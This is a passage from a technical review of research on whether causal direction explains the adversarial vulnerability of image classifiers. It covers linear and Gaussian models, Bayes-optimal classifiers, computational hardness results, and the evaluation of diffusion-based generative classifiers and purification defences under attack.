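These verdicts don't settle the direction. People tend to group pictures that look alike, so clusters of images will usually match people's labels even if the image causes the label. Annotators have also learned the categories from similar images, so the labelling mechanism isn't independent of p(x). The method does show that these datasets have the statistical pattern expected of anticausal data. If that pattern makes networks vulnerable, an anticausal verdict might support the hypothesis even where the labels come from annotators. But the argument from interventions would no longer explain the vulnerability,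 because intervening on the image changes what an annotator writes.

### Language tasks with a known direction

Text datasets often give a clearer record than image datasets of whether the input or the label came first. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, by Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, sorted common language tasks by causal direction. Summarising text and tagging a sentence's grammar are causal, because people produce the summary or the tags from the text. Inferring an author's characteristics from their writing and judging a review's sentiment are anticausal, although a reviewer who supplies both the text and a star rating seems more like the writer who records her own digits.

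Other tasks can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the dataset was made. For the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators chose a piece of text and wrote a question to fit it, so the answer came first and predicting it is anticausal. For Natural Questions, people found answers to existing search queries, so predicting the answer is causal. Researchers often combine such datasets without regard to direction.

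Jin and colleagues checked whether the independence of mechanisms holds for translations. They compressed sentence pairs in two ways, either the original first and then the translation given the original, or the reverse. The principle implies that the first way should take less space, and it did in five of six datasets, the exception being French translated into English. For English originals with Spanish translations, the first way took about 2,080 kilobits and the second about 2,427. They knew of no reliable way to test the significance of these differences.

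They also reviewed published results. Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 percentage points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 in 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011), which fits the group's earlier prediction about semi-supervised learning. Adapting a model to a new kind of text improved performance by 5.18 points in causal tasks and 1.26 in anticausal ones (p = 0.023). They warn that selection bias and differences in the effort researchers put into each task may have exaggerated both gaps.

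None of these analyses measures adversarial robustness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reproduces the table of language tasks and claims that causal direction has important implications for adversarial examples, among other things. The results on language tasks don't support the part of the claim about adversarial examples.

One of Jin and colleagues' experiments would have suited such a test well. They encrypted English sentences by moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which is equally easy in both directions. They added noise to either the original or the encrypted sentence in each pair and treated the noisy sentence as the effect. This let them choose the causal direction while keeping the two sentences similar in length and content. Without unlabelled data, models that predicted the effect scored 17 to 19 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text that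 runs from 0 to 100, and models that predicted the cause scored about 8.

This is some evidence that mechanisms are easier to learn than their inverses, as Kilbertus and colleagues believed. Training on unlabelled data then raised the anticausal scores by 38 points and the causal ones by 2 to 4. But in this extra training the models learned to remove noise from text, which is close to what the anticausal task required, so the gap may be partly due to the method. Adversarial attacks on the same models would have compared the robustness of the two directions with similar inputs and identical architectures.

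### The 2021 footnote

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* states the hypothesis only for the causal setting, where the function the classifier must learn is itself one of the independent mechanisms. A causal model specifies which interventions are allowed, and the mechanism is by definition valid under all of them. If a predictor approximates such a mechanism, adversarial examples "should be harder to find", though a footnote adds that attacks may still exploit inaccuracies in the approximation.

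The footnote concedes a great deal. Suppose f is the true mechanism and the learned function h differs from it by at most δ at every input, including altered ones. For any perturbation r,

|h(x + r) − h(x)| ≤ |f(x + r) − f(x)| + 2δ

So if δ is small, an attacker can't move the prediction much further than the true effect moves. But a learned function may fit well only where training inputs were common, as Schölkopf and colleagues warned in 2012, and an attacker can search for inputs elsewhere.

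Together with the dispute over direction, this makes the hypothesis hard to refute with any single result. If someone fools a causal predictor, defenders of the hypothesis can blame the approximation, say that editing pixels in a file isn't an allowed intervention, or say that the task was really anticausal. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* cites supporting evidence from analysis by synthesis and from a defence that reconstructs images before classifying them, but that evidence doesn't compare the two directions.

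The comparative claim could still be shown to be false, though. Researchers would have to decide the direction of each task before running any attacks and keep the comparison fair in other respects, so that imperfect approximation affected both groups. If the causal predictors turned out to be no harder to fool, a defender could appeal to the footnote only by arguing that causal mechanisms are harder to approximate than their inverses, which is the opposite of the intuition behind the hypothesis. Photographs are poor material for this test because researchers can't agree on their direction, but the direction is clear in some other tasks, such as predicting a physical system's behaviour from its initial state.

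## 2018–2024: is the fault in the direction or in the learned network?

There is no agreement on the causal direction of photographs, but in a mathematical model researchers can choose which variable causes which. They can then work out the best possible predictor and attack it. If that predictor is fragile, the fault is in the task. The fault is in how networks learn if the best predictor is robust but trained networks are still fragile.

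### Two exact classifiers give the same answers

Because Bayes' rule is an identity, a generative classifier with the exact p(x|y) and p(y) computes the same posterior as a discriminative classifier with the exact p(y|x), for every input that can occur. For example, both give a 69% probability that a cold Austrian station is at high altitude. The two classifiers have the same decision boundary, so if changing one possible input into another fools one classifier, it also fools the other.

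So modelling p(x|y) can improve robustness in only three ways. First, real classifiers are never exact, and a generative classifier's errors may be harder to exploit. Second, a generative classifier may behave better on inputs that never occur in the data, where p(x) is zero and the posterior is undefined. If it assumes Gaussian pixel noise, it still classifies these inputs based on distance, while a discriminative network's answer is an arbitrary result of its training. Third, a generative classifier can compute p(x) and reject improbable inputs, as deep Bayes did.

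The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the case of missing inputs formally. It assumes that a fixed function gives the true label of each input, and defines a Bayes classifier as one that agrees with this function wherever data occur. A Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input, but it can have them if the data leave gaps. A classifier that makes mistakes on the data may or may not have adversarial examples.

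This result assumes that the input determines the true label, which is often false in anticausal tasks because the same hastily written mark can be a 1 or a 7. If an attacker turns a clear 7 into such a mark, the label is still 7, but the exact posterior may favour 1. A Bayes classifier can then be fooled even though its answer is the best guess for the altered image.

### One strong effect of the label

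Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, use a small linear model to explain why ordinary training produces predictors that rely on effects. It has three inputs:

x₁ := u₁

y := a·x₁ + u_y

x₃ := u₃

x₂ := b·x₃ + c·y + u₂

The u's are independent noise with mean zero. x₁ is a cause of y, and x₂ is an effect. x₃ is a co-parent of y, which means that it also causes x₂ but has no influence on y. It still helps to predict y, because subtracting b·x₃ from x₂ removes variation that doesn't come from y.

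With unlimited data, linear regression gives the inputs these weights, where σ_y² and σ₂² are the variances of u_y and u₂:

w₁ = a·σ₂² / D

w₂ = c·σ_y² / D

w₃ = −b·c·σ_y² / D

D = σ₂² + c²·σ_y²

For example, let a, b and c all be 1, and let u_y and u₂ have variances of 1 and 0.01. D is then 1.01, and the weights are about 0.01, 0.99 and −0.99. The regression gives almost no weight to the cause, x₁, because adding the other two inputs reduces the variance of the prediction error from 1 to about 0.01.

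If an attacker raises x₂ by 1, the prediction rises by 0.99 and y stays the same. Cai and colleagues conclude that the most robust predictor would use only the cause, with weights a, 0 and 0. Intervening on x₁ doesn't make this predictor less accurate, but it doesn't make the full regression less accurate either. Raising x₁ by 1 raises y by 1 and therefore x₂ by 1, so the regression's prediction also rises by 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. This match is exact even with unrounded weights.

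Ignoring x₂ makes predictions much less accurate, though. With these numbers, the full regression has a smaller mean squared error than the cause-only predictor until the attacker moves x₂ by about 1, or ten standard deviations of its noise. The prediction also moves slightly less than x₂ does, so the example, like the argument from interventions, doesn't explain why a tiny attack should do so much damage.

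A weaker effect does make the regression magnify changes in x₂. If c is 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the weight on x₂ becomes 5. Because y now has only a small influence on x₂, the regression has to multiply small differences in x₂ to recover y.

### Which interventions change the posterior

Cai and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear models in three propositions. The first is that the exact posterior of y depends only on y's causes, its effects and its co-parents (the other causes of those effects).

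The second proposition is that intervening on an effect of y changes p(y|x), but intervening on a co-parent doesn't, unless the co-parent is also an effect of y. This is because the joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, one for each variable, and those that don't involve y cancel in p(y|x). A co-parent's mechanism cancels, so replacing it makes no difference, but an effect's mechanism involves y, so replacing it changes p(y|x).

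In the linear example, raising x₃ by 1 also raises x₂ by 1, and their contributions to the prediction cancel. If an attacker instead adds 1 to the recorded value of x₃, x₂ stays the same and the prediction falls by 0.99. The loan applicant who understates a debt likewise changes the record without changing the debt itself.

In the third proposition, Cai and colleagues treat an image as the effect of several latent variables, one of which is y. If an attacker changes the latent variables but not the process that generates the image from them, p(y|x) can change only if the joint distribution of the latent variables changes. Lengthening a shadow without moving the lamp or the object that casts it, for example, would change that distribution.

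The test used artificial pictures of a pendulum, a lamp and the pendulum's shadow. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had to classify the pendulum's angle into one of 50 intervals. Random changes to the shadow's length fooled it in 84% of cases. Random changes to the lamp's angle, with the shadow moved to match, fooled it in 58%.

The order fits the theory, but 58% is far too high for an intervention that should be nearly harmless. Cai and colleagues attribute it to imperfections in the images from their generative model. In a separate test on artificial numerical data, changing a co-parent had no effect on the predictions. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection from the altered shadows, which fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 83% of cases. But a change in a shadow's length is easy to see, so these attacks differ from the tiny perturbations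 that the direction hypothesis is meant to explain.

The advice to rely on causes doesn't help an image classifier either. If y is the depicted object, every pixel is an effect of y, so the classifier observes no causes of y. If it ignored all effects, it could only guess the most common label. Its robustness therefore depends on which effects it uses and how they respond to y.

### Many weak effects

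An invented example with many effects and no causes separates direction from fragility. Suppose y has mean 0 and variance 1, and each of 10,000 inputs is

x_i := c·y + noise_i

where the noise in each input is independent and has variance 1. For n inputs, the best linear prediction of y is

ŷ = c·(x₁ + … + x_n) / (1 + n·c²)

An attacker who raises every input by epsilon moves this prediction by epsilon·n·c / (1 + n·c²). The table gives the result for epsilon = 0.1.

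| Strength of each effect, c | Weight on each input | Variance of the error without an attack | Shift in the prediction under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.00099 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

All three rows describe anticausal prediction with the same number of inputs and the same noise, yet the shift varies by a factor of 50. The same attack moves the prediction no further than it moves each input when the effects are strong, but by about one standard deviation of y when c is 0.1.

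Increasing y by 1 moves every input by c. If c is 0.1, an attacker who adds 0.1 to every input has the same effect on the inputs as increasing y by 1. No predictor given only these inputs can distinguish the two cases, whether it models p(x|y) or p(y|x). If c is 1, the attacker would have to add 1 to every input, which someone would probably notice.

Making the predictor less sensitive reduces its accuracy. Halving all the weights in the middle row halves the shift but raises its error variance without an attack from about 0.01 to 0.26.

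Anticausal tasks may naturally have many weak effects, at least in images, where a single label influences thousands of pixels. A defender of the direction hypothesis could cite this, but many weak causes are common too. Thousands of genetic variants each slightly influence a person's height, and a model that predicts height from all of them would also respond to many small changes that push its prediction in the same direction.

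As with messenger RNA, though, the prediction should change if someone actually changes the variants. The causal direction therefore determines whether a shift in the prediction is an error. The size of the shift depends on the number and strength of the links. The hypothesis holds only if shifts are also larger in anticausal tasks, which the definition of anticausal prediction does not imply.

### When the most accurate classifier is the fragile one

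In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analyse a classification task of the same kind. They first draw a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and then generate every input from it. The first input, x₁, equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d inputs is Gaussian with mean η·y and variance 1, where η is small.

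Each weak input is only slightly correlated with the label, but the average of all d weak inputs is normally distributed with mean η·y and variance 1/d. If η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak inputs, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak inputs to exceed 95% accuracy.

An attacker can shift each feature other than x₁ by 2η, or 0.06, towards the wrong label. These features then have exactly the distribution that the wrong label would have produced, and the classifier based on their average is right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy under any max-norm perturbation smaller than 1.

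Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at a max-norm limit of 2η is at most

δ·p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 is the ratio of cases in which x₁ is right (95% of the clean data) to cases in which it is wrong (5%). To classify the 5% correctly, a classifier has to let the weak inputs override x₁. The attacker starts with a case in which x₁ is right and reverses the weak inputs. The result looks just like a clean case with the opposite label and a wrong x₁, so the weak inputs override x₁ again and the classifier gets it wrong.

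This task is fragile and anticausal, which fits the direction hypothesis. But the reliable input, x₁, is also an effect of the label. It is reliable because the label changes it by 2, which is too much for a small perturbation to undo, while the label changes each weak input by only 0.06.

A perfect generative model offers no protection. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, if x₁ is right and the weak inputs have their typical values in an attacked case, Bayes' rule with the exact p(x|y) favours the wrong label by odds of more than 3 million to 1.

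A classifier could stop the attack just described by refusing to answer whenever x₁ disagrees with the weak inputs. But it would also refuse about 5% of clean inputs, and an attacker could make it refuse nearly all the rest.

Training matters in this model too. Tsipras and colleagues considered a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the inputs and tries to leave a wide margin between the classes. If the weak inputs are made slightly more predictive, ordinary training gives the SVM more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes it rely on x₁, so its clean and robust accuracy are both p. This improves robustness by giving up the information in the weak inputs, without reversing the direction of prediction or learning how the inputs arise.

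On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. Training only on more strongly correlated pixels made it more robust without any adversarial training, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. So the theoretical model describes at least part of what happens with real digits. It can't establish that robust and accurate classifiers are impossible for photographs, because it was built to make them impossible.

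### Images whose best classifier is known

Nobody knows how robust the optimal classifier for real photographs would be. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) therefore used realistic generated images. They fitted a separate model to real images from each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new images from these models. They knew p(x|y) exactly for both classes of generated images, so they could compute the optimal classifier.

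Each model is a mixture of factor analysers, which approximates the curved set of images in a class with many flat patches. It generates an image by sampling a patch, then a point on that patch, and adding a little noise to the pixels. Richardson and Weiss built 12 pairs of classes from photographs of faces and three from MNIST digits. Every task is anticausal, because the class comes first and determines the distribution of the image.

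They proved that symmetry between the classes can make the optimal classifier robust. Suppose every patch has the same small pixel noise and the same amounts of variation along it, and the closest patches of different classes are d apart. As the noise shrinks to zero, the optimal classifier withstands any ℓ2 perturbation smaller than d/2 on almost every image. This limit is the same as for two classes with one noisy image each, and it doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

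Asymmetry can have the opposite effect. If the images of one class barely vary in some direction, while the images of the other vary in every direction, nearly every image of the first class lies very close to the optimal boundary.

An invented example with a single input variable shows why. Suppose classes a and b are equally common and both have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for a and 1 for b. The optimal classifier predicts a only between about −0.03 and 0.03, because values outside this range are more likely under b. An attacker can therefore get the most typical member of a classified as b by moving it just over 0.03. The exact generative model is vulnerable because such a small change is strong evidence against a when nobody has tampered with the input.

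Richardson and Weiss made two versions of each dataset to test this. In the symmetric version, all patches had pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the asymmetric version, each class had one extra component with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fooling the optimal classifier for male and female faces took an average ℓ2 change of 3.3 in the symmetric version but 0.9 in the asymmetric one. For the digits 0 and 6, the figures were 3.0 and 0.5. On the faces, changes below 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 were easy to see.

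So an anticausal task can have a robust optimal classifier, and a small change to p(x|y) can make the optimal classifier fragile without changing the causal direction. Richardson and Weiss note that this also limits analysis by synthesis, because even a classifier based on the true generative model can be arbitrarily vulnerable.

### Networks that miss a robust solution

Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional networks and two kinds of SVM on the symmetric datasets, where they knew that a robust and accurate classifier existed. A linear SVM scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, and an RBF SVM scores it by its distance from selected training images of each class.

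The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier on five of the datasets.

| Task | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Glasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

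The networks were at least 98% accurate on clean images in all 15 tasks, but they were always easier to fool than the optimal classifier. Using wider and deeper networks or training on up to a million images did not make them more robust. Even when each class was a single face plus noise in 49,152 dimensions, a network learned a fragile rule although the optimal rule was robust.

The direction of prediction can't explain this gap, because the optimal classifier, the network and the RBF SVM all predicted the same cause from the same effects. The RBF SVM was also fairly robust without a generative model. It is discriminative, but it compares whole images by distance, as does the nearest-neighbour classifier that Schott and colleagues tested on digits.

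The RBF SVM's robustness is less certain than the optimal classifier's. No theorem supports it, and Richardson and Weiss mostly tested it with a simple gradient attack. The attack failed to fool the SVM on between 4% and 26% of the images, depending on the task, even though they set no limit on the size of the changes. An unlimited attacker could always replace an image with one from the other class, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. It may have overestimated the changes needed on other images. The SVM was also less accurate than the networks on most of the face datasets, with clean accuracy as low as 86%.

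For the optimal classifier, theory and experiment agree. Images in the male and female dataset were on average 6.2 away from the nearest patch of the other class. The theory predicts that an attack needs to cover half that distance, 3.1, which is close to the 3.3 it needed in the experiment. The finding that the networks are fragile is equally well supported, because a stronger attack could only make them appear more fragile.

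Adversarial training made the networks more robust, but the only setting that gave a robust classifier also reduced clean accuracy considerably. This trade-off wasn't inherent in the task, since the optimal classifier was both robust and nearly 100% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues had described a task in which the trade-off is unavoidable, so the loss of accuracy from adversarial training can come from either the data or the learning method.

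Networks trained on real faces were also easy to fool, while fooling RBF SVMs required visible changes. The same was true for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, although there the SVMs' clean accuracy was on average 7 percentage points lower. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for these photographs, so these results can't show how much of the networks' fragility was avoidable. The artificial faces provide some evidence, because networks trained on them were only about 5 points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real ones.

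### When a robust classifier is hard to learn

A robust classifier may exist and still be out of reach. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
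4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They argued against the second possibility by proving that, for a broad range of tasks, a robust classifier can be learned from relatively few examples if one exists. These include tasks in which a neural network of moderate size could generate the images of each class. The proof uses a learner that compares all candidate classifiers, which may take exponential time.

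They constructed a task with an easy but fragile solution and a robust but hidden one to show that the third possibility can occur. One input is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. A linear classifier can predict the label from this input, but an attacker can erase the difference between the classes by changing it by ρ.

The other inputs contain a more robust signal. Along a few hidden directions, the two classes cluster around different sets of points, and the clusters are far enough apart to withstand much larger perturbations. In all other directions, both classes are Gaussian noise. Even along the hidden directions, their averages, variances and many further statistics match those of a Gaussian, so a learning algorithm that isn't given these directions can detect almost no difference between the classes.

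Bubeck and colleagues proved that finding the robust solution takes an exponential number of statistical queries. A learner using these queries gets approximate averages over the data but can't inspect individual examples. Most common learning methods, including gradient descent, work this way. The theorem doesn't cover nearest-neighbour classification, which does inspect individual examples, but Bubeck and colleagues expect it to need exponentially many of them.

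In a follow-up later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) removed the restriction to statistical queries. They constructed a task for which there is a classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the examples themselves, and proved that learning the task is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

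These theorems are the rigorous counterpart of the comparison that Kilbertus and colleagues made with one-way functions. However, Kilbertus and colleagues were concerned with the difficulty of inverting a mechanism, whereas the hard part of the task with hidden directions is learning the mechanism. Anyone who knows the directions can invert it easily, because the clusters reveal the class.

A generative classifier would face the same obstacle. If it learned from statistical queries, its model of p(x|y) would treat the robust signal as Gaussian noise in both classes and leave out the hidden clusters. It might still learn the fragile input, and an attacker could then fool it by changing that input.

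Hard learning problems also exist in the causal direction. Bubeck and colleagues mention parity with noise, in which the inputs are random bits and the label indicates, with occasional errors, whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Learning it also takes an exponential number of statistical queries, and it is just as hard if the bits cause the label.

Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether natural images resemble these constructed tasks. The results on artificial faces suggest the fourth possibility, at least for that kind of data. If the RBF SVM is as robust as it appears, an ordinary algorithm learned a reasonably robust classifier from the same images on which the networks learned fragile ones.

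## 2023–2026: diffusion models and other large generative classifiers

Until 2021, generative classifiers for photographs were either inaccurate or easy to fool. Diffusion models, which power most image generators, solved the accuracy problem. Several groups turned them into classifiers in 2023, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested one under attack in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. Researchers could now seriously test, on photographs, the second prediction that modelling p(x|y) makes a classifier harder to fool.

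### Classifying an image by denoising it

To train a diffusion model, engineers add Gaussian noise to images and train a network to predict that noise. The network sees the noisy image, the noise level and the image's label. A diffusion classifier reuses this network to label an image x:

1. It adds noise to the image: x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α_t and σ_t set the mix of image and noise at level t.
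2. For each possible label y, the network predicts the noise, and the classifier records the squared error of this prediction.
3. It repeats this at many noise levels and picks the label with the lowest average error.

If the photograph shows a cat, the network should remove the noise more accurately when its label input is "cat" than when it is "dog". With a weight w_t for each noise level, the average error is

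E(y) = average over t and ε of w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Apart from a constant, −E(y) is a lower bound on log p(x|y). If all labels are equally common and the bound is tight, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σ exp(−E(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image x, because subtracting the predicted noise from x_t leaves a reconstruction of x. The error in the predicted noise is the ℓ2 distance between this reconstruction and x, multiplied by √α_t/σ_t. The classifier therefore compares the image with one reconstruction per label, much as ABS did for digits. But it starts each reconstruction from a noisy copy of the image, so it doesn't need an encoder or a search for latent causes.

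A diffusion classifier needs one pass through the network for every label at every noise level. With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, it needs 10,000 passes, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues changed the last layer of the network so that a single pass covers all ten labels. They also tried using fewer noise levels, which hardly affected accuracy on unaltered inputs but made the classifier much easier to fool.

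The amount of computation grows with the number of labels. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes a common shortcut that tests every label on 25 noisy copies of the image, then compares the five most promising labels using 250 copies each. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, this still takes more than 26,000 passes through the model per image.

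### Results under attack

The table below gives the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly. Chen, Dong and colleagues ran their tests on 512 random CIFAR-10 images, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points for most of the figures.

| Classifier | No attack | Max norm up to 8/255 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network adversarially trained for the max norm | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
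| Network adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 |
| Score-based generative classifier (2021) | 95.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| Purification, then an ordinary network | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Purification, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The plain diffusion classifier did far better than the score-based one that Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues built in 2021, but it still got nearly two thirds of the images wrong under max-norm attacks. It did better under ℓ2 attacks, partly because they were smaller. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit in the table. Since this classifier has no encoder, its failures are further evidence against the third prediction, that attacks on generative models work through the encoder.

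To improve the result, Chen, Dong and colleagues purified each image before classifying it, a method they call likelihood maximization. It uses five gradient steps to make the image easier to denoise without a label, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The combined method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), reached 75.67% accuracy against max-norm attacks, 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, but the network trained for ℓ2 attacks did better than RDC against those attacks.

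They also offer a theoretical argument for expecting robustness. They derived the best possible diffusion model for a finite set of images that included the test images, and the classifier based on it had 100% robust accuracy. This model denoises by averaging the stored images of each class, giving the closest ones the most weight. An attacked image lies very close to its stored original, so the result doesn't show how an accurate model would treat images it hadn't stored.

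*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tested another diffusion classifier, which had a clean accuracy of 89.44%. Under 40 steps of PGD with an epsilon of 0.05, its accuracy fell to 42.30%, while the accuracy of every other network in the comparison fell to zero.

The adversarially trained networks map pixels directly to labels, so like ordinary networks they predict a cause from its effects. Yet the best of them resisted the max-norm attack on 70.9% of images. Predicting causes from effects therefore isn't enough by itself to make a classifier as fragile as an ordinarily trained one. It might still account for some of the 22 points this network lost under attack, but the comparison can't test this because it includes no task of predicting effects from causes.

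Generative models contributed to that network too, because a diffusion model generated some of its training images. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), models that do well on the RobustBench leaderboard still rely on adversarial training, which a diffusion model can improve by supplying extra images and useful internal features. RobustBench's rules exclude classifiers that run an optimisation loop, so RDC isn't eligible.

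### Were the attacks strong enough?

An earlier defence, DiffPure, gives reason for caution. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary network. Its designers reported robust accuracy of about 71% at a max-norm limit of 8/255. A proper attack has to average the gradient over the random noise and follow it through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. When Chen, Dong and colleagues did this, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 44.53%.

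Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found a similar figure, 42.75%. They saved memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing each step to compute the gradient. The same attack reduced accuracy to 35.29% for a second type of diffusion purifier and to 6.08% for a purifier built on an energy-based model, another kind of generative model. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate estimate of 45.83% for a diffusion defence. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that accuracy kept falling, but ever more slowly, as the attacker averaged over more random draws.

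RDC's gradients are much less random than DiffPure's, so randomness is a smaller problem. But RDC's likelihood maximization is a kind of purification, and differentiating through it requires second derivatives. So Chen, Dong and colleagues used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the purification normally but computes the gradient as if purification left the image unchanged.

The classifier kept 69.92% accuracy under BPDA and 69.53% under an attack using exact gradients, which is almost no difference. Memory limits restricted this comparison to a version with one purification step instead of five. Another attack favoured altered images that were already easy to denoise, which purification might leave unchanged. It was slightly less effective than BPDA.

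*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a reason to distrust BPDA here. BPDA works well against purifiers that blur or compress an image, because they change clean images very little. It works much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images substantially. The problem may be milder for RDC, whose purification can't change any pixel by more than 8/255. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, the basis of most of the RDC tests, overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences.

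Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on RDC that uses exact gradients through all five steps, though Du and colleagues' memory-saving method should make one feasible. Until someone does, RDC's robust accuracy of 75.67% is best read as an upper bound. The plain diffusion classifier's 35.94% is more reliable because AutoAttack could use that classifier's gradients directly.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also tried an attack that warps an image slightly instead of changing its brightness. It reduced the accuracy of the four main adversarially trained networks to between 3% and 5% but left the plain diffusion classifier at 93.55%, exactly its accuracy without an attack. This result also looks too good, because an attack that has no effect may not be working, although the classifier might be that robust to warping.

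### A guarantee that comes from noise

A proof would remove the doubt about attacks, and the same group looked for one. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, started from the fact that a diffusion classifier averages the network's output over Gaussian noise. Moving an image slightly barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the average can't change quickly, however erratic the network is. They proved that for any perturbation r,

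|p(y|x + r) − p(y|x)| ≤ L ‖r‖₂

where the constant L depends on the noise levels and their weights, but hardly at all on the number of pixels. If the most likely label leads the next one by a probability gap g, no ℓ2 change smaller than g/(2L) can alter the answer.

Even with the largest possible gap, g = 1, this guarantees an ℓ2 radius of less than 0.39 for the model. The average radius over test images was 0.156, about a third of the ℓ2 limit in the attacks and less than a tenth of 1.74, the ℓ2 size of a full max-norm attack. The proof also relies on little that is specific to generative models. It needs a network with bounded outputs and an average over noise, and what the network has learned about images affects only the gap g.

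For larger guarantees they turned to randomized smoothing, a general method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the answer is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99% to 1%, for example, R is 0.58. Because the votes come from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

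Diffusion classifiers normally take clean images as input, so Chen, Dong and colleagues derived a version for noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 91.2%. It was guaranteed to label 82.2% of images correctly under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.25, 70.7% for changes of up to 0.5 and 54.5% for changes of up to 0.75. No future attack within these radii can lower the figures, but even the largest radius is too small to cover every change allowed by the usual max-norm limit.

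The price is enormous. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels, which multiply to 100 million passes through the network for one image. (The paper itself gives a billion.)

### Two models with causal diagrams

Two papers from 2024 combined generative models with explicit causal diagrams. *CausalDiff*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, divides the causes of an image into essential features, such as the shape of a horse's eyes and ears, and all others, such as the horse's colour and the background. In its diagram, the essential features cause both the label and the image, so the task is confounded rather than causal.

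They first tried the idea on 2,000 artificial data points that followed this diagram. Under PGD with a max-norm limit of 6.4, the model that separated the two kinds of feature kept at least 71.8% accuracy, while a discriminative model had already fallen to zero at a limit of 1.2. A plain generative classifier lost little accuracy under attack but had the lowest accuracy without one. It could also be fooled with a smaller ℓ2 change than the discriminative model (1.12 compared with 2.14), the opposite of what the second prediction implies.

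CausalDiff had an average robust accuracy of 86.39% on CIFAR-10, which isn't comparable with RDC's 75.67% because that figure covers only max-norm attacks. The previous best figure was 4.01 points lower than CausalDiff's and equals RDC's average over max-norm, ℓ2 and warping attacks. CausalDiff also purifies each image before classifying it, so it is hard to evaluate for the same reasons as DiffPure and RDC.

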